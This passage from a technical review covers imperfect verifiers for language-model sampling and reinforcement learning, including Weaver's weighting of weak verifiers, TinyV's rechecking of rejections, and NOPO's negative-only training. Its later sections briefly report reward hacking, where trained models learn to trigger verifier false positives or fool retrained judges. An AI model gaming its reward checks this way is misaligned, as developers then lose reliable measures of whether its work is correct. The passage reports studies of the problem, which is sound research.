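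To test the method, Iyengar fitted it on half of the tasks and applied its choices to the other half. On GPQA, the choices came within 0.02 percentage points of the best option in hindsight, averaged over budgets. Always using one check lost 2.6 points and always using nine lost 3.8. On MATH-500, one check was nearly optimal and nine lost 1.7 points. Another version of the method lost 0.11 points on GPQA, while an otherwise similar version that assumed the checks were independent lost 0.53.

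On SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT skipped the verifier when the agent made one attempt, used a lenient threshold for two attempts and used a stricter one for four or more. Its average loss was 0.33 points, compared with 2.6 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. When it used the same error rates for every task, its loss rose to 2.4 points.

Shared failures also limit the gain from sampling a second model. On MATH, mixing samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would have added about 5 points if the models failed independently, but it added only 1.6 because they mostly fail on the same problems. The strongest model can also be a poor choice on a small budget. Always using it lost 12 points on MATH, mainly because small budgets did not cover even one of its samples.

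A developer can save compute without this planning by stopping at the first accepted response, because further samples don't make a random accepted response more likely to be correct. On programming problems, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised success by about half a point.

These results come from published samples, so nobody has shown that the method works in a live system. The pilot also has to resemble the tasks and models in use. In one test on coding agents, a small pilot of older agents led to forecasts far too low for newer ones.

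### Weighting several weak verifiers

A majority vote gives good and bad verifiers equal weight, so adding weak verifiers to a good one can make the result worse. Suppose a verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 votes with two weak ones that have T = 0.6 and F = 0.4. If their errors are independent, the majority has T = 0.79 and F = 0.21. Its J is 0.58, compared with 0.8 for the good verifier alone.

Bayes' rule weights the verifiers' verdicts better than a majority vote does. When errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by T/F and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F). If the good verifier accepts a response and both weak ones reject it, the odds rise by a factor of 9 × (2/3)² = 4, but a majority vote would reject the response.

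Such weights require each verifier's error rates, which normally means labelling many responses. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimate them mostly from how often verifiers agree. If errors are independent, the covariance between the verdicts of verifiers i and j is

p(1 − p) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ

Three verifiers give three such equations, which determine all three values of J up to a common sign if p is known. To fix the sign, one has to assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance. Each verifier's acceptance rate then gives its T and F. The Weaver method fits all pairs at once and estimates p from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions.

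Shared errors are also a problem here, because two verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often, and that agreement would be counted as accuracy in the equations. Weaver discards verifiers with very high or very low acceptance rates, and doing so also weakened the dependencies among the rest.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and judges to choose among 100 responses by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

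| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Most common answer, no verifier | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The gap between Weaver and the plain average overstates the value of weighting, because Weaver also used more verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured an advantage of 2.4 to 10.1 points for Weaver. Running more than 30 verifiers on every response takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a small 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by 99.97%.

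Weaver turns each score into an accept-or-reject vote before combining the votes, which discards the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one. To measure the loss, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on labelled responses, once with the original scores and once with votes. Using votes lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.4 points on five benchmarks. When labels were scarce, though, votes did about as well as scores and were more robust. A score of 0.8 means different things from different verifiers, and learning those differences requires labels.

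Weaver's gains may not carry over to every setting. When Iyengar selected answers by the published Weaver scores, accuracy on MATH-500 was 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was about 43%, below the 46% to 49% for a single judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but they used a different version of Llama and a smaller set of questions, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

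### Rechecking only the rejections

If a verifier mostly errs in one direction, rechecking all its verdicts wastes effort. TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. This is the "either accepts" rule with two different verifiers. With T₁ and F₁ for the checker, and T₂ and F₂ for the second verifier on the rejected answers, the combination has

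T = T₁ + (1 − T₁)T₂ and F = F₁ + (1 − F₁)F₂

The second verifier raises J only if T₂/F₂ is greater than (1 − F₁)/(1 − T₁). For a checker with T₁ = 0.8 and no false positives, that threshold is 5. A second verifier with T₂ = 0.9 and F₂ = 0.05 has a ratio of 18 and raises J from 0.8 to 0.93. But the combination accepts 5% of wrong answers, so precision falls from 100% to 83% at p = 0.2 and to 29% at p = 0.02. For a checker that accepts only 35% of correct answers, as one did on general-science questions, the threshold is 1.5.

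According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV improved the trained models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. They note that TinyV's false positive rate is not reported. In another study they cite, a rule-based checker combined with a model-based verifier added 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer.

Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that using TinyV to recheck rejected answers lowered the scores of three out of four models. False positives may be the cause, but another possible cause is that they rechecked only a tenth of the rejections, so the same correct answer could be rewarded in one group and rejected in the next.

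When unit tests miss bugs, a second check should instead cover only the programs they accept. This also requires few extra checks on hard problems, where the tests accept few programs.

### Learning only from rejections

A developer without a second check can still treat acceptances and rejections differently. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, consider verifiers that are reliable only when they reject a response. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have a bug. The researchers measured the following rates for responses by Qwen3-4B before training.

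| Benchmark and verifier | Rejected responses that are wrong | Accepted responses that are wrong | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 12.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 10.8% |
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| OlympiadBench, the model checks itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% |

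The public tests have a similar F on all three programming benchmarks, but their acceptances are much less reliable on TACO because its base rate is lower. The figures imply that the model solves about 6% of TACO's problems per attempt and 25% of those in the other two. The self-check on OlympiadBench is nearly always right when it rejects an answer, but it accepts almost everything. Its rates imply a T above 0.99 and a J of only about 0.12.

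The 100% figures are guaranteed because Xu and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes the public tests. A faulty test that rejects working programs would not lower these figures, and Wang and colleagues found many such tests in CodeContests.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) makes rejected responses less probable and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty on a response fades once the model writes it less often than the original model did. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of responses in the group that passed, so a group with no accepted responses has no effect. Without this scaling, the model might replace one set of failures with another.

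In the table, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct under the full evaluation. The model is again Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Measure | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | pass@1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| CodeContests | pass@16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| CodeContests | pass@512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | pass@1 | 26.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
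| LiveCodeBench | pass@16 | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | pass@512 | 42.3% | 41.7% | 50.9% |

Averaged over all five benchmarks, pass@16 was 52.9% with NOPO, 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training. NOPO led except on OlympiadBench with the larger Qwen3-8B, where GRPO did slightly better. The self-check in that case rejected only 8.8% of wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from.

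NOPO hardly improves the first attempt, so a developer who returns a single unchecked answer should prefer GRPO. NOPO's gains at high k help only someone who can recognise the correct attempt. Pass@k is calculated as if the correct attempt could always be identified, but NOPO is meant for settings without a perfect verifier.

The results also don't show that ignoring acceptances protects the model from false positives. Probabilities sum to one, so lowering the probability of rejected responses raises the probability of accepted ones, including those accepted by mistake. At the start of training, before the push against rejected responses begins to fade, NOPO's expected update on a prompt points in the same direction as the update from ordinary pass/fail rewards, because, as shown earlier, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected direction.

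NOPO's advantage may therefore come from the fading push, which lets the model keep a wider variety of solutions. Training with both methods on complete tests would help to settle this. If NOPO still led at high k when acceptances were reliable, false positives could not be the main reason for its lead.

### Precision, recall or Youden's index

According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues advise putting precision first, which conflicts with Rad and colleagues' advice to maximise J. The experiments behind the precision-first advice don't support it well, because they can't separate the effects of the two error rates.

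Each recommendation is right under certain conditions:

- **Precision** should come first when samples are cheap and the developer returns or keeps only accepted responses, particularly if a wrong one does more harm than none. For a given model and prompt, this means choosing the highest T/F.
- **Recall**, or T, should come first when F is practically zero, because false negatives are then the only remaining error. It also matters most when there are very few samples, or when training has nearly solved the prompts and most rejections are mistakes.
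- **J** is the right measure for reinforcement learning with random errors if the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It then gives the size of the average update. For standard GRPO, or for the number of responses a reliable update takes, φ at the model's current base rate is better.

None of these is a safe guide if the model can learn to trigger false positives, because training will change the rates. The developer then needs to know F for the kinds of response that training could make common.

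A verifier with low precision can still be useful if the developer treats its verdicts as evidence instead of as a filter. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the model's most common answer served as the reference. Using a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% to adjust the weight of each answer's vote improved results in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that the same verifier rejected made results worse.

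### What a more accurate verifier adds

Improving the verifier helps most when the current one is poor. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems, using language models as verifiers to predict the outcome of each unit test. The best validation reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one, and 0.900 when the tests were run. They did only one training run with each verifier, and the two verifiers differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made.

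Once the verifier is fairly good, further accuracy may add little. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a language model trained to compare answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify library on a fixed test set. But using xVerify instead of Math-Verify to provide rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

The theory of random errors makes such a small gain plausible. On mathematics, rule-based checkers accept roughly 90% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones. With T = 0.9, F = 0 and p = 0.5, φ is 0.90, so even a perfect verifier would cut the number of responses needed for a reliable update by only 18%. Much of that advantage disappears if training runs long enough for progress to level off. Models can also learn to avoid the formats that a checker rejects, but those errors still count against the checker on a fixed test set. On general-science questions,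 where a checker may accept only 35% of correct answers, a perfect verifier would need about a fifth as many responses, so the same improvement in accuracy should help much more.

A verifier that is more accurate on a test set can be worse for training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better models.

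Fixing a verifier's worst errors may be a better use of effort than raising its average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that auditing 16 programs per problem could predict which test suites in Zhang's experiment would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of those false rewards. When a model can trigger an error at will, though, repairs tend to be incomplete. In one case, researchers retrained a judge on the inputs that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

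Occasionally using a much better verifier can also help. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step meant that learning was delayed but did not plateau. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.
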